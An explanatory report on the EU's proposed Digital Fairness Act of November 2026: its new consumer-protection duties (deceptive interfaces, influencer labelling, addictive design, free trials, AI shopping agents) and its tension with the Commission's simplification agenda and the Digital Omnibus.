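# The Digital Fairness Act and the EU's simplification agenda

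## Background: two Commission programmes that met in November 2026

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a proposed European Union law on how businesses may advertise and sell to consumers and design the services consumers use, especially online. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the proposal on 11 November 2026, one week after promising less red tape in its 2027 work programme. Technology companies saw a contradiction. Peters wrote *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) the same day for CCIA Europe, one of their trade associations, contrasting Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis's promise of "less red tape and complexity" with a 40-article regulation in areas that EU law already covers. The Commission answers that replacing 27 national texts with one EU-wide text is itself a simplification.

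### From proposal to law

The DFA is still a proposal and does not yet bind anyone. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend the text. In most fields, both must agree on identical wording before it becomes law. They usually reach agreement through trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. Neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog summarised the proposal in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a day after the Commission published it.

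The time this takes varies a great deal, judging by the dates in the European Commission's *Simplification*, its running list of omnibus proposals, each of which amends several existing laws at once. In February 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some corporate sustainability reporting, and the legislators passed this in seven weeks. They took a year to pass a proposal from the same package that changed the reporting duties themselves. The Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that loosens or merges EU digital rules, has also progressed unevenly. Parliament and Council adopted the half on artificial intelligence in under eight months, but the half on data protection, cookies, data sharing and cyber reporting had not reached trilogues after a year. Duball reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026) that the Council settled its position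 on 22 October 2026. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hoped Parliament would settle its own in the first quarter of 2027. A parliamentary adviser at the same conference expected the talks in Parliament to run past February. There is little reason to think the DFA will move faster.

EU laws are mainly regulations or directives. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state. A directive sets out what national law must achieve, and each state then writes its own version, which lawyers call transposition. The versions differ, and some governments add extra requirements, a practice Brussels calls gold-plating. McGrath gave the usual argument for regulations in San Francisco, when he spoke about a separate company-law plan. He said that with a directive, "you could end up with 27 versions" (LaCasse, 2026, *European Commissioner McGrath discusses digital simplification,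 upcoming Digital Fairness Act proposal*).

A regulation makes the legal text uniform, but authorities may still apply it differently. The EU's current data protection law, which has applied since 2018, is a regulation, yet McGrath told the same audience that the main request he heard about it was for consistent application, because 27 national authorities handle the cases. The DFA would turn an existing directive into a regulation. That directive already harmonises fully, meaning that member states may generally be neither stricter nor laxer than its text, so the change would do less to align the wording of national laws than to align how authorities and courts read them. In the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission cites "divergent national interpretations" as one reason for the change. Its second reason is that it could not take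 over enforcement in selected cases, as it proposes to do in a companion law, without a directly applicable text. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog takes this second reason to be the real motive.

### The laws already in force

Five existing laws come up again and again in the dispute.

- The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), from 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices by any trader who targets consumers in the EU, before, during and after a sale. An annex lists practices that are unlawful in all circumstances. The DFA would repeal this directive and re-enact its substance.
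- The Consumer Rights Directive (CRD), from 2011, governs what a trader must tell a buyer and gives the buyer a right to withdraw from a contract made at a distance.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the duties of online intermediaries, with the heaviest ones for very large platforms and search engines.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs when organisations may process personal data and what counts as valid consent.
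- The AI Act regulates artificial intelligence systems according to the risk they pose, and prohibits a few uses outright.

All five laws already address dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. EuroISPA's *Joint industry statement on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists the UCPD, the DSA, the GDPR's rules on giving and withdrawing consent, and the AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques. The law firm Freshfields adds the CRD, which since a 2023 revision has covered dark patterns in financial contracts made at a distance. Freshfields also notes that the DSA's ban applies only to online platforms and excludes any practice that the UCPD or the GDPR covers. Counting the laws therefore does little to establish whether a gap exists.

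### The simplification agenda

The simplification agenda is the Commission's programme to lower the cost of complying with EU law. Its political backing comes from the heads of state and government. In the Budapest declaration of 8 November 2024, which the Council of the EU cites in *Simplification of EU rules*, they called for a "simplification revolution" to restore European competitiveness.

The Commission set numerical targets for that in February 2025. Until then it had aimed to cut only the cost of reporting. Now it would cut all administrative costs, by at least 25% for companies in general and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had put those costs at €150 billion for 2022, so the Commission aimed to cut a quarter of that, €37.5 billion, by the end of its term in 2029 (Eunews, 2025). "Simplification is not deregulation," Dombrovskis said at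 the launch, and McGrath later repeated this almost word for word.

Administrative costs are the costs of paperwork in a broad sense, such as filing reports, keeping records, labelling goods and informing buyers. The Commission separately counts the cost of changing a product or service to meet a new standard, which the target does not cover. Redesigning a checkout page to comply with the DFA would be a cost of this second kind, so the Commission could meet its target in full while such costs rose.

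The main instrument is the omnibus. The Commission proposed twelve between February 2025 and June 2026, on subjects from farm subsidies to tyre labels. In its latest count, it estimates that these and other simplification measures up to 31 July 2026 would save over €22 billion net a year, plus a one-off €5.6 billion. The twelve omnibuses account for €14 billion of the annual savings. The Commission's earlier total, from June 2026, was €15 billion a year. Two more omnibuses later that month added only about €2 billion, so most of the increase came from other proposals. In August, Dombrovskis told Parliament that companies would save more than €18 billion a year, about half the target, as Bonini reported in *Simplification* (2026). His figure covers only companies, while the farming omnibus also counts savings for national administrations, which may partly explain why it is lower than €22 billion.

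The Commission writes on its simplification page that its initiatives "have resulted in" these savings. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) is more accurate in stating that they "could save" €22.3 billion a year "once fully implemented". The savings are forecasts of what companies will stop spending, and part of the sum depends on laws that do not exist yet. In February 2026 the European Policy Centre's *Tracking progress in the EU's simplification effort* (2026) found most measures still under negotiation. By late November the legislators had finished four of the twelve omnibuses (sustainability, investment, farming and defence), passed parts of four more, and passed nothing from the remaining four. The Commission's estimates for the four finished packages add up to roughly €8.2 billion a year, a little over a third of the total.

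The Commission expects €1.2 billion a year from the Digital Omnibus, about a twentieth of the €22.3 billion total. The DFA came out after the July cut-off, so the total does not yet include any administrative costs the Act would add or remove.

### What the 2027 work programme promised

Each autumn the Commission publishes a programme of what it intends to propose the following year. The programme of 4 November 2026 continues the simplification agenda "across the board", with further simplification in transport, housing and digital policy, and a package for banks. It also proposes a "Pact against gold-plating", under which governments would disclose what they add to EU rules and review those additions regularly. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counted 18 pending proposals that the Commission would withdraw. The Commission had also opened 874 infringement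 procedures against member states, the most in ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026).

CCIA Europe overstates the programme when it reads it as a formal pledge to enforce existing rules first. The same document says the Commission must "deliver, implement and enforce further ambitious policies" and protect children from online harm, and it lists new initiatives on many subjects. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's foreword to the European Commission's first annual report on simplification, in 2025, supports the industry's position better. In it she described a new institutional culture that "prioritises improving existing rules over creating new ones". Each side can quote her because the DFA both improves existing rules and creates new ones.

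### How the Digital Fairness Act came about

The DFA began with a mission letter, the brief that a Commission president gives each incoming commissioner. Von der Leyen sent it to McGrath, who was to take charge of justice and consumer protection, on 17 September 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Digital Fairness Act*. She asked him for a Digital Fairness Act against "unethical techniques and commercial practices", and named dark patterns, marketing by social media influencers, online profiling and addictive design, which means features such as autoplay and endless scrolling that encourage compulsive use.

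The Commission published its evaluation of the main consumer directives, the Fitness Check, only on 3 October, sixteen days after the letter. The evaluation found gaps but, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, made no recommendation on the format or content of future action. The decision to address those gaps with a new act was political. It also had support from Parliament, which had asked for legislation against addictive design in December 2023, and from the Council, which in February 2026 recognised a "need to address existing regulatory gaps" in consumer law.

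From early on, McGrath presented the plan as good for companies too. In April 2025 he told retailers in Brussels that it would be "both a pro-consumer and pro-business initiative" and would reduce administrative work, particularly for smaller firms, as Armangau reported in *EU Digital Fairness Act is for business as much as consumers* (2025). He expected a proposal by mid-2026. At a conference on AI governance the same year, he said the DFA would cut the information that traders must repeat in purchases such as those inside apps, and would "neither duplicate nor reopen" matters that adopted laws already address, according to Andrews in *EU commissioner lays out suite of AI governance, consumer protection goals* (2025). The repeal of the UCPD seems at odds with that promise, even though the Commission says it carries the old rules over.

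The public consultation opened in July 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission launches open consultation on the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act* (2025) again listed "simplifying rules for businesses" among the aims. The Commission then included the DFA in its *Commission work programme 2026* (2025), in which 25 of 47 legislative initiatives had a significant simplification element. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing written before the proposal, places the act under the heading of democracy and values, with a date in the last quarter of 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission announced the act again in the 2030 Consumer Agenda, its consumer policy plan for the rest of the decade, and published the Digital Omnibus the same day.

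In March 2026 a group of trade associations complained in a letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement on Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that the Commission was presenting as simplification what looked like "additional layers of regulation". McGrath still placed the DFA within "an ambitious agenda of simplification and modernisation" at a Dublin conference in mid-2026, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026) reports. But his argument had shifted. In San Francisco, LaCasse reports, he conceded that the act was coming when "the trend is toward simplification", and defended it on the ground that without an EU law "we see more and more national initiatives". This claim about costs that businesses would avoid in future is harder to test than the earlier one about lighter paperwork today.

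### Timeline

| Date | Simplification agenda | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2023 | | Parliament calls for legislation against addictive design |
| 17 September 2024 | | Von der Leyen's mission letter asks McGrath for the act |
| 3 October 2024 | | Commission publishes the Fitness Check |
| 8 November 2024 | EU leaders adopt the Budapest declaration | |
| February 2025 | Commission extends its targets to all administrative costs and proposes the first omnibus | |
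| April 2025 | | McGrath promises a "pro-consumer and pro-business" law |
| 17 July to 24 October 2025 | | Public consultation |
| 21 October 2025 | 2026 work programme: 25 of 47 legislative initiatives simplify rules | The same programme schedules the act for late 2026 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | 2030 Consumer Agenda announces the act |
| 16 March 2026 | | Trade associations write to the Commission against the act's direction |
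| 24 June 2026 | Commission proposes the eleventh and twelfth omnibuses | |
| 27 July 2026 | AI half of the Digital Omnibus enters into force | |
| September 2026 | | Commission proposes the EU KIDS Act, on protecting children online, which also covers addictive design |
| 22 October 2026 | Council settles its position on the other half of the Digital Omnibus | |
| 4 November 2026 | 2027 work programme promises further simplification | |
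| 11 November 2026 | Commission proposes a directive to simplify consumer rules | Commission proposes the act in the same package |
| First quarter of 2027 | McGrath's hoped-for date for Parliament's position on the rest of the Digital Omnibus | |

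## What the Digital Fairness Act would add

Much of the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) carries over existing law from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) in a new form. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum lists the additions, which are rules on dark patterns, influencers, personalisation, spending, addictive design, prices and contracts. These rules make up Chapter III, on "digital fairness", which contains nearly twenty fairly specific obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

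### What carries over from the 2005 directive

The regulation would take over the UCPD's general clause, its provisions on misleading and aggressive practices, and the practices already on its blacklist. The general clause covers unfair practices that the more specific provisions miss. It bans a practice that falls short of professional diligence (the care and skill a consumer may reasonably expect of a trader) and is likely to materially distort consumers' decisions.

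All of this also applies offline. A salesman who makes customers believe they cannot leave the shop without signing breaks the law today, and would still break it under the DFA. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the act's title a misnomer for this reason and suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead. The DFA would keep the existing exceptions, which let member states be stricter on matters such as financial services, real estate and doorstep selling.

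Some wording changes only codify interpretations of the UCPD that have emerged over the years. Article 3(3), for example, would make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". This matters because, outside its blacklist, the UCPD prohibits a practice only if it is likely to affect such a decision, and someone scrolling through a free video feed is not buying anything. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD does not bind courts, but a regulation would. Article 5(3) similarly rewords the test for vulnerable consumers so that personal circumstances can count as well as age or disability.

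The stated aim has widened too. Article 1 of the consolidated *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* refers to practices "harming consumers' economic interests". The Commission's memorandum for the DFA adds consumers' "mental and physical wellbeing". The difference matters mainly for addictive design, where people often lose time or sleep rather than money.

### Why a breach of the new chapter is unfair in itself

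Under the UCPD, an authority that wants to stop a practice outside the blacklist must show that the practice is misleading or aggressive, or that it fails the general clause. Each of these routes includes a test of the likely effect on consumers' decisions. Article 5(4)(c) of the DFA would remove this test for Chapter III by making any breach of the chapter unfair in itself. An influencer who left the required label off a paid post would act unlawfully even if every follower knew about the payment.

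The same article gives consumers access to the general clause's remedies, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Since a 2019 amendment, these have included compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

The change would help authorities most with duties they can check with a screenshot, such as showing a label or a price in euros. It would help less with Article 10(1) on deceptive interfaces or Article 13 on personalised prices, because those articles require a judgement about likely manipulation or harm. Authorities would still have to argue that point, but under a different article.

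Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with Chapter III. A trader who provided the required off switch but hid it five menus deep would probably breach this article.

If Parliament and Council adopted the proposal unchanged, the main new duties would be these:

| Subject | Who must comply | Type of rule | Content | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive interfaces (Art. 10) | Every trader with an online interface | Ban | No design that is likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort choices | Authorities must show the likely effect, except for ten blacklisted designs |
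| Influencer disclosure (Art. 11(1)–(2)) | Influencers | Duty | Label each commercial post with one of two fixed terms | Only promotion in exchange for payment |
| Influencer content (Art. 11(3)–(5)) | Influencers | Ban | No direct appeals to minors to buy; no dangerous products or products barred from advertising | Some of this is already unlawful |
| Use of influencers (Art. 11(6)) | Brands and other traders | Duty | Make sure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencer complies | The trader may choose the means |
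| Personalised advertising (Art. 12) | Traders, except platforms under equivalent DSA rules | Ban | No profiling-based ads to minors or with sensitive data | For minors, "reasonable certainty" about age |
| Personalised prices (Art. 13) | Traders | Conditional ban | No harmful profiling-based prices for minors or vulnerable consumers | Likely harm and "reasonable certainty" |
| Virtual currencies (Art. 14) | Traders who price items in paid-for virtual currency | Duty | Show the value in real money; disable the currency for minors until a parent approves | The second duty covers only products for, or known to be used by, minors |
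| Paid progress in games | Game providers | Ban | No pay-to-win or pay-to-progress | Minors only |
| Addictive design (Art. 17) | Traders whose services have the listed features | Off switch | Let consumers turn the features off | Features may stay on by default for adults |
| Event tickets | Sellers who use dynamic pricing | Duty | Show the current and the highest possible price in virtual queues | No cap on prices |
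| Free trials | Subscription sellers | Duty | Send a reminder and obtain express confirmation before charging | Free trials only |
| Customer service | Traders | Duty | Let consumers communicate with a human | |
| AI shopping agents | Traders | Consumer rights | Keep the consumer in control of automated purchases | |
| Circumvention (Art. 29) | Traders | Ban | No conduct that undermines Chapter III | |

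### Deceptive interfaces and the ten blacklisted designs

Article 10(1) would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Because likelihood is enough, an authority would not have to prove that the interface had misled anyone. The wording comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), where it binds only online platforms. Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, so it would cover an airline's booking page as well as a social network.

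Much of what the article bans is already illegal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the example of a shop that falsely claims to have only five items left, according to Ströbele Romero's *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026), which also describes most of the other new rules. But the UCPD already treats false information about a product's availability as misleading if it is likely to sway a purchase. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, and blames its persistence on the complex assessments authorities must make to prove unfairness.

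The blacklist is the Commission's remedy for that. Article 10(2) refers to a new Part III of Annex I, with ten designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. They include

- fake notifications
- repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision
- deliberately complicated ways of refusing.

Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), published two days before the proposal, also lists free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions as a "trap".

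For a blacklisted design, an authority would need to prove only that the trader used it. This is easy for a fake notification, because the authority can check whether there was a real message. The other two examples are more open to dispute, because someone still has to decide how many requests to reconsider are too many, and whether a refusal that takes four clicks is deliberately complicated or just badly designed. Even so, the dispute would be about the screen itself rather than its effect on a hypothetical average consumer, which is much harder to prove.

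### Influencers

Article 3(15) of the DFA would define influencers as traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products "in exchange for payment". Article 11(1) would require them to disclose the commercial intent of each communication clearly and prominently, with the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". A general notice on the influencer's profile or a vague hashtag would therefore not be enough. On platforms covered by the DSA, influencers would have to use the declaration tool that those platforms must already provide.

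Hidden advertising is already illegal under the UCPD. A trader who conceals the commercial intent of a practice commits a misleading omission if this is likely to affect a consumer's decision. The DFA would add a fixed label and, through Article 5(4)(c), a breach that an authority can establish by looking at the post.

Article 11(3) is a similar mixture. It bans direct appeals to minors to buy something or to pester their parents for it, which the UCPD's blacklist has prohibited in advertisements since 2005. It also bans influencers from presenting products as suitable for minors when they are not, and from hiding commercial intent, "in particular" in content that minors make or appear in. Paragraphs 4 and 5 ban influencer marketing for dangerous products and for products that are illegal to advertise. Other laws already bar those advertisements, but consumer authorities could now treat them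 as unfair practices too.

The largest change may be Article 11(6), which would require brands and other traders to ensure, by contract or other appropriate means, that the influencers they use comply. Authorities could then pursue the traders rather than thousands of individual creators. Brands would have to write the requirement into their contracts and presumably check some of the posts.

### Personalised advertising and prices

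Articles 12 and 13 concern profiling, which in data protection law means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests or finances.

Article 12 would ban traders from using profiling to target advertising at consumers they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. It would also ban advertising to consumers of any age that relies on profiling with sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. The DSA already imposes both bans on online platforms, so Article 12 excludes platforms and extends the bans to other traders. It would not affect most targeted advertising to adults. According to Ströbele Romero, a Commission official told journalists that such advertising remains a lawful business model.

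Article 13, on prices, is narrower still. A trader would break it only by using profiling to personalise a price, in a way "reasonably likely to cause harm", for someone it knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor or vulnerable. The article would presumably allow a student discount, as well as a higher price for a well-off adult who an algorithm predicts will pay it. However, the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD) already requires traders to tell buyers when they have personalised a price by automated means.

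Under both articles, traders need not process extra personal data to find out whether a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The articles therefore don't impose a general duty to check ages, which the Commission leaves to its proposed EU KIDS Act. A trader's obligations also depend on what it knows about its customers. A game company that asks for a date of birth at registration knows its customers' ages, while a web shop that lets people buy as guests mostly does not. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that the bans are narrower than the headlines suggest.

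German online retailers read the proposal differently. Elisa Rudolph, a lawyer at their association bevh, objected in a press release, APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), that traders would have to prove they did not know an advertising audience included vulnerable customers, and that nobody could say how they were supposed to know. Article 12 gives limited support for this, because it mentions minors and sensitive data but not vulnerable adults, who are covered by the pricing rule and the general vulnerability test. If Rudolph is right about the burden of proof, though, the exemption from collecting data would help traders less than it seems to, because a trader with no data about its customers would have little evidence to prove that it did not know.

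### Virtual currencies and spending in games

Articles 14 to 16 deal with spending inside apps and games. Article 14 covers the coins or gems that players buy with real money and spend on other items. Traders would have to show what each item costs in real money, or an estimate of it. Article 14 probably allows an estimate because sellers offer these currencies in bundles, and larger bundles have a lower price per coin.

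A stricter rule would apply to products that are directed at minors or that the trader knows minors use. The trader would have to disable virtual currencies for minors by default, and they could be activated only with a parent's approval. This rule depends on the product's audience, whereas Articles 12 and 13 depend on what the trader knows about the individual consumer. A company whose game is popular among children could not avoid the rule by never asking players their age, but it would still need a way to tell which players are minors before it could disable the currencies for them.

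The proposal would also ban pay-to-win and pay-to-progress features for minors, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), which summarises the Commission's announcement. Adults could still use these features, which let players buy an advantage over others or a faster way to the next level. The ban is one of the most far-reaching rules in the chapter because game companies would lose this entire source of revenue from minors.

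The UCPD has no specific provisions on any of this. The European Commission notes that the directive predates in-app purchases and that authorities have had to rely on its general rules.

### Addictive design

Article 17 names features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app and resets to zero after a missed day. For the most part, the article would require traders to let consumers turn such features off. Virkkunen said the option must be "very visible".

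This rule adds to consumer law, which has so far had no rule about features that keep people on a service without selling them anything. It is also one of the milder rules in the proposal, since traders may leave these features on until the user objects. Virkkunen said this was because many adults like them, such as streaks in apps for exercise or language learning. The Commission considered turning the features off by default for everyone but decided against it. The EU KIDS Act would ban them for children.

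People tend to leave default settings alone, so the effect of Article 17 would depend heavily on how and when the switch appears. A single question when someone first opens an app would reach far more people than an entry in the settings. The ban on circumvention and the blacklisting of complicated refusals would limit how difficult a company could make the choice.

Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature could be unlawful under Article 10 or the general clause even if the trader provides an off switch. For example, Ströbele Romero lists misleading push notifications among the features that consumers could turn off, but fake notifications are on the blacklist, so an off switch does not excuse them. A company would want to know whether a message such as "your friends are waiting for you" counts as misleading or fake. If complying with Article 17 were a complete defence, consumers could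 end up with less protection against some designs than the general clause gives them now. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the legislators to rule this out explicitly.

### Tickets, subscriptions and customer service

Dynamic pricing means that a seller raises or lowers prices with demand, sometimes while buyers are still waiting in an online queue. For cultural and sports events, the DFA would require companies to show people in the queue the current price in real time and the highest price it could reach. The rule would not ban dynamic pricing or cap prices, but sellers would have to set a maximum price before they could display one. Fans could then leave the queue early if they could not afford that maximum.

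An earlier amendment to the UCPD added a ban on some ticket resales to the blacklist, according to the legislative database Parltrack. The ban was aimed at traders who use automated software to get around limits on how many tickets one person may buy. The DFA would carry this ban over and add the price display, which applies to original sales as well as resales.

For subscriptions, the Commission promises contracts that are easier to cancel and "an end to unwanted automatic renewals". The actual rule on renewals may be weaker than that promise. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of academics' comments, list automatic renewals among the subjects of the act's transparency duties, which suggests that traders could still renew contracts automatically if they informed the customer properly. Easier cancellation can build partly on the CRD, which has required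 an online function for withdrawing from a contract since June 2026. That function covers only the short period after the purchase, usually fourteen days, so it does not help someone who wants to leave after a year.

The rule on free trials goes further. At present, a trader may let a free trial turn into a paid subscription if it said so clearly at the start. Under the DFA, the consumer would get a reminder when the trial ends and would enter a paid contract only if they then expressly confirmed it. Under Article 17, by contrast, a user who does nothing keeps the addictive features.

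Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law in Osnabrück, finds the trial rule convincing but regrets that it covers only free trials. A trader could avoid it by charging one euro for the first month. An authority might invoke the ban on circumvention against a trader who switched from free to one-euro trials to avoid the rule, but the case would be difficult to win because the text leaves that option open. Parliament and Council could close the gap more simply by amending the rule.

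The DFA would also give consumers a right to communicate with a human in customer service, across consumer services in general. EU law already contains narrower versions of this right. The DSA bars online intermediaries from relying solely on automated tools for contact with their users, and buyers of financial services online can ask for human intervention before they sign. For companies that have replaced most of their support staff with chatbots, the DFA's broader requirement could be among the more expensive duties in the act.

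### AI agents that buy for a consumer

An AI shopping agent is software that searches for a product, chooses an offer and completes the purchase on a person's instructions. According to EUbusiness's summary of the announcement, the Commission promises consumers "clear rights when using an AI agent to buy products on their behalf". Busch and colleagues say the rules should ensure that consumers keep control over automated purchasing decisions, and they include AI agents among the subjects on which traders would have to be transparent.

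Rules for AI purchasing agents have the least precedent of all the additions. The UCPD is written throughout for a human being who sees the advertisement, reads the price and decides. Busch counts these agents among the subjects that neither the DSA nor the AI Act regulates, and therefore considers them a gap. The general ban on deceptive interfaces protects consumers from designs that deceive them, but when an agent uses the interface, a false countdown or a hidden fee acts on software. A court could reason that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving the person behind it, but the wording of Article 10(1) does not make that obvious.

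The rule's value will depend on what control means in practice. Requiring consumers to approve each purchase would keep the risk of unwanted orders small but remove much of the convenience. A spending limit set in advance would be more convenient but would protect consumers less well against a poor choice within the limit. The rule's value will also depend on whether the duty falls on the company that supplies the agent or on the shop that accepts the order. These may be different businesses, and the shop may not know that an agent placed the order.

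### How the blacklist could grow

Until now, only Parliament and Council could change the UCPD's blacklist, by passing a new law. In April 2018, for example, the Commission proposed the law that would later include the ban on reselling bot-bought tickets, and traders had to comply with it only from May 2022. Article 10(3) of the DFA would let the Commission add or modify blacklisted designs by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under a power in the original law. Parliament or Council can block a delegated act within a set period or withdraw the power, but they cannot amend the act. Article 17 would give the Commission a similar power to add to the list of addictive features.

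The EU treaties allow such delegation only for the "non-essential" elements of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute about whether new outright bans qualify. The Commission can argue that Article 10(1) already prohibits every deceptive interface, so naming another one merely applies a decision the legislators have taken. A trader can reply that blacklisting a design removes the chance to show that it is harmless in a particular case, and that the list might include a design a court would have accepted under the general rule. The Commission's argument is weaker for Article 17, which has no general ban behind it, so each feature added to the list would create a new duty.

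Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but find it too narrow, because it covers only the digital part of the blacklist. Banning a new trick used in shops or on doorsteps would still require a full legislative procedure. They propose moving the power to Article 5 so that the Commission could update the whole list.

The delegated acts make the DFA's long-term cost to companies hard to estimate, since the list of bans may have changed by the fifth year. But the Commission does not have to add bans. If it put simplification first, it could leave the list at ten for years, and it might even soften some entries, since Article 10(3) also allows it to modify them.

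### When the rules would apply

Under Article 40, the regulation applies 12 months after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this short for a law that requires companies to redesign interfaces "across the entire B2C internet", meaning wherever businesses deal with consumers online. Organisations had longer to prepare for earlier digital laws, with two years for the EU's data protection regulation and, for most online intermediaries, 15 months for the DSA.

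Companies would have more warning than that, because the negotiations come first and the main duties are already public. Busch and colleagues cite a timeline on which the act would apply in full by 2030 at the latest, so it could enter into force as late as 2029. The period matters more for anything that Parliament and Council add or rewrite in the final weeks of negotiation. For example, a company that started work on the Commission's off switch in 2027 could then have a year to turn the same features off by default.

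## What the Commission is removing or relaxing

Digital businesses would get most of their relief from the Digital Omnibus, which predates the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) by a year. RTÉ reported that Michael McGrath, the commissioner behind the DFA, also spoke at the launch of the omnibus. A companion directive to the DFA and a few of the DFA's own articles would also provide some relief.

### AI rules: a delay and a new ban

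Parliament and Council dealt with the AI half of the Digital Omnibus first because the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act uses "high-risk" for systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May and finished their formal votes in June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

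Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The core duties remain, including risk assessment, technical documentation and human oversight. Companies that had not started preparing can put off the cost by up to 16 months, but those that had already hired staff and consultants for August 2026 will recover little of that spending.

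The same law also adds a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The Commission had not proposed it. Parliament and Council added it during the negotiations, and they could also add duties to the consumer simplification directive or remove some from the DFA.

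### Data rules: what the Commission and the Council want

The data half would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive (a 2002 law that covers cookies and unsolicited marketing), the Data Act and the rules on reporting cyber incidents. As part of tidying up the law, the Commission wants to merge three other laws on sharing and reusing data into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The disputes are mostly about the GDPR and the cookie rules.

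The member states' ambassadors in Brussels failed to reach an agreement on 7 October 2026. They agreed on a 179-page text on 21 October, and the Council circulated it the next day, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The final version protects trade secrets more strongly, which Germany had insisted on. Germany still voted against it, as did Austria and Estonia, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Three votes were too few to block it. Rudl also cites government sources who say that Germany wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand. The Commission prepared an impact assessment for the DFA, so it studied the new duties more formally than the relaxed rules.

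| Subject | Law today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Any information about a person who can be identified | Coded data falls outside the GDPR for holders who cannot identify the person | Same definition as today, plus a new article on coded data |
| AI training | Companies often rely on their "legitimate interest", which is open to legal challenge | The GDPR expressly accepts this basis | Same idea, with a right to object |
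| Cookies | Consent for all but strictly necessary ones | Rules move to the GDPR, with more exemptions | Rules stay in the ePrivacy Directive, with six exempt purposes |
| Browser signals | No EU-wide duty to obey them | Websites must obey them | Deleted |
| Asking again after a refusal | No fixed wait | Six months | Four months |

The first row concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key separately. Suppose a hospital sends coded patient records to a research company that has no access to the key. Under the Commission's proposal, the records would no longer be personal data for the company, and the GDPR would not apply to what it did with them. The Council rejected this change, and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it kept the existing definition. Rudl thinks the Council only appeared to keep it,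 and Rijo describes the outcome as a "relative" definition, which depends on who holds the data.

A September 2025 ruling helps reconcile these accounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether that organisation can realistically identify the people concerned. Leaving the definition alone keeps that ruling in place, so the Council and the Commission are closer than they seem, although a court can refine its case law more easily than legislators can change a definition. The Council also wants the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, to advise on suitable coding techniques.

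The Council adopted the Commission's idea on AI training. A new GDPR article would let developers train AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of their legitimate interest, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. They would still have to show that people's interests and rights did not outweigh that interest, a condition European Newsroom noted in the original proposal. Many developers already train their models on this basis, so the new article would mainly reduce their legal risk. An online shop that buys a finished chatbot would gain little directly.

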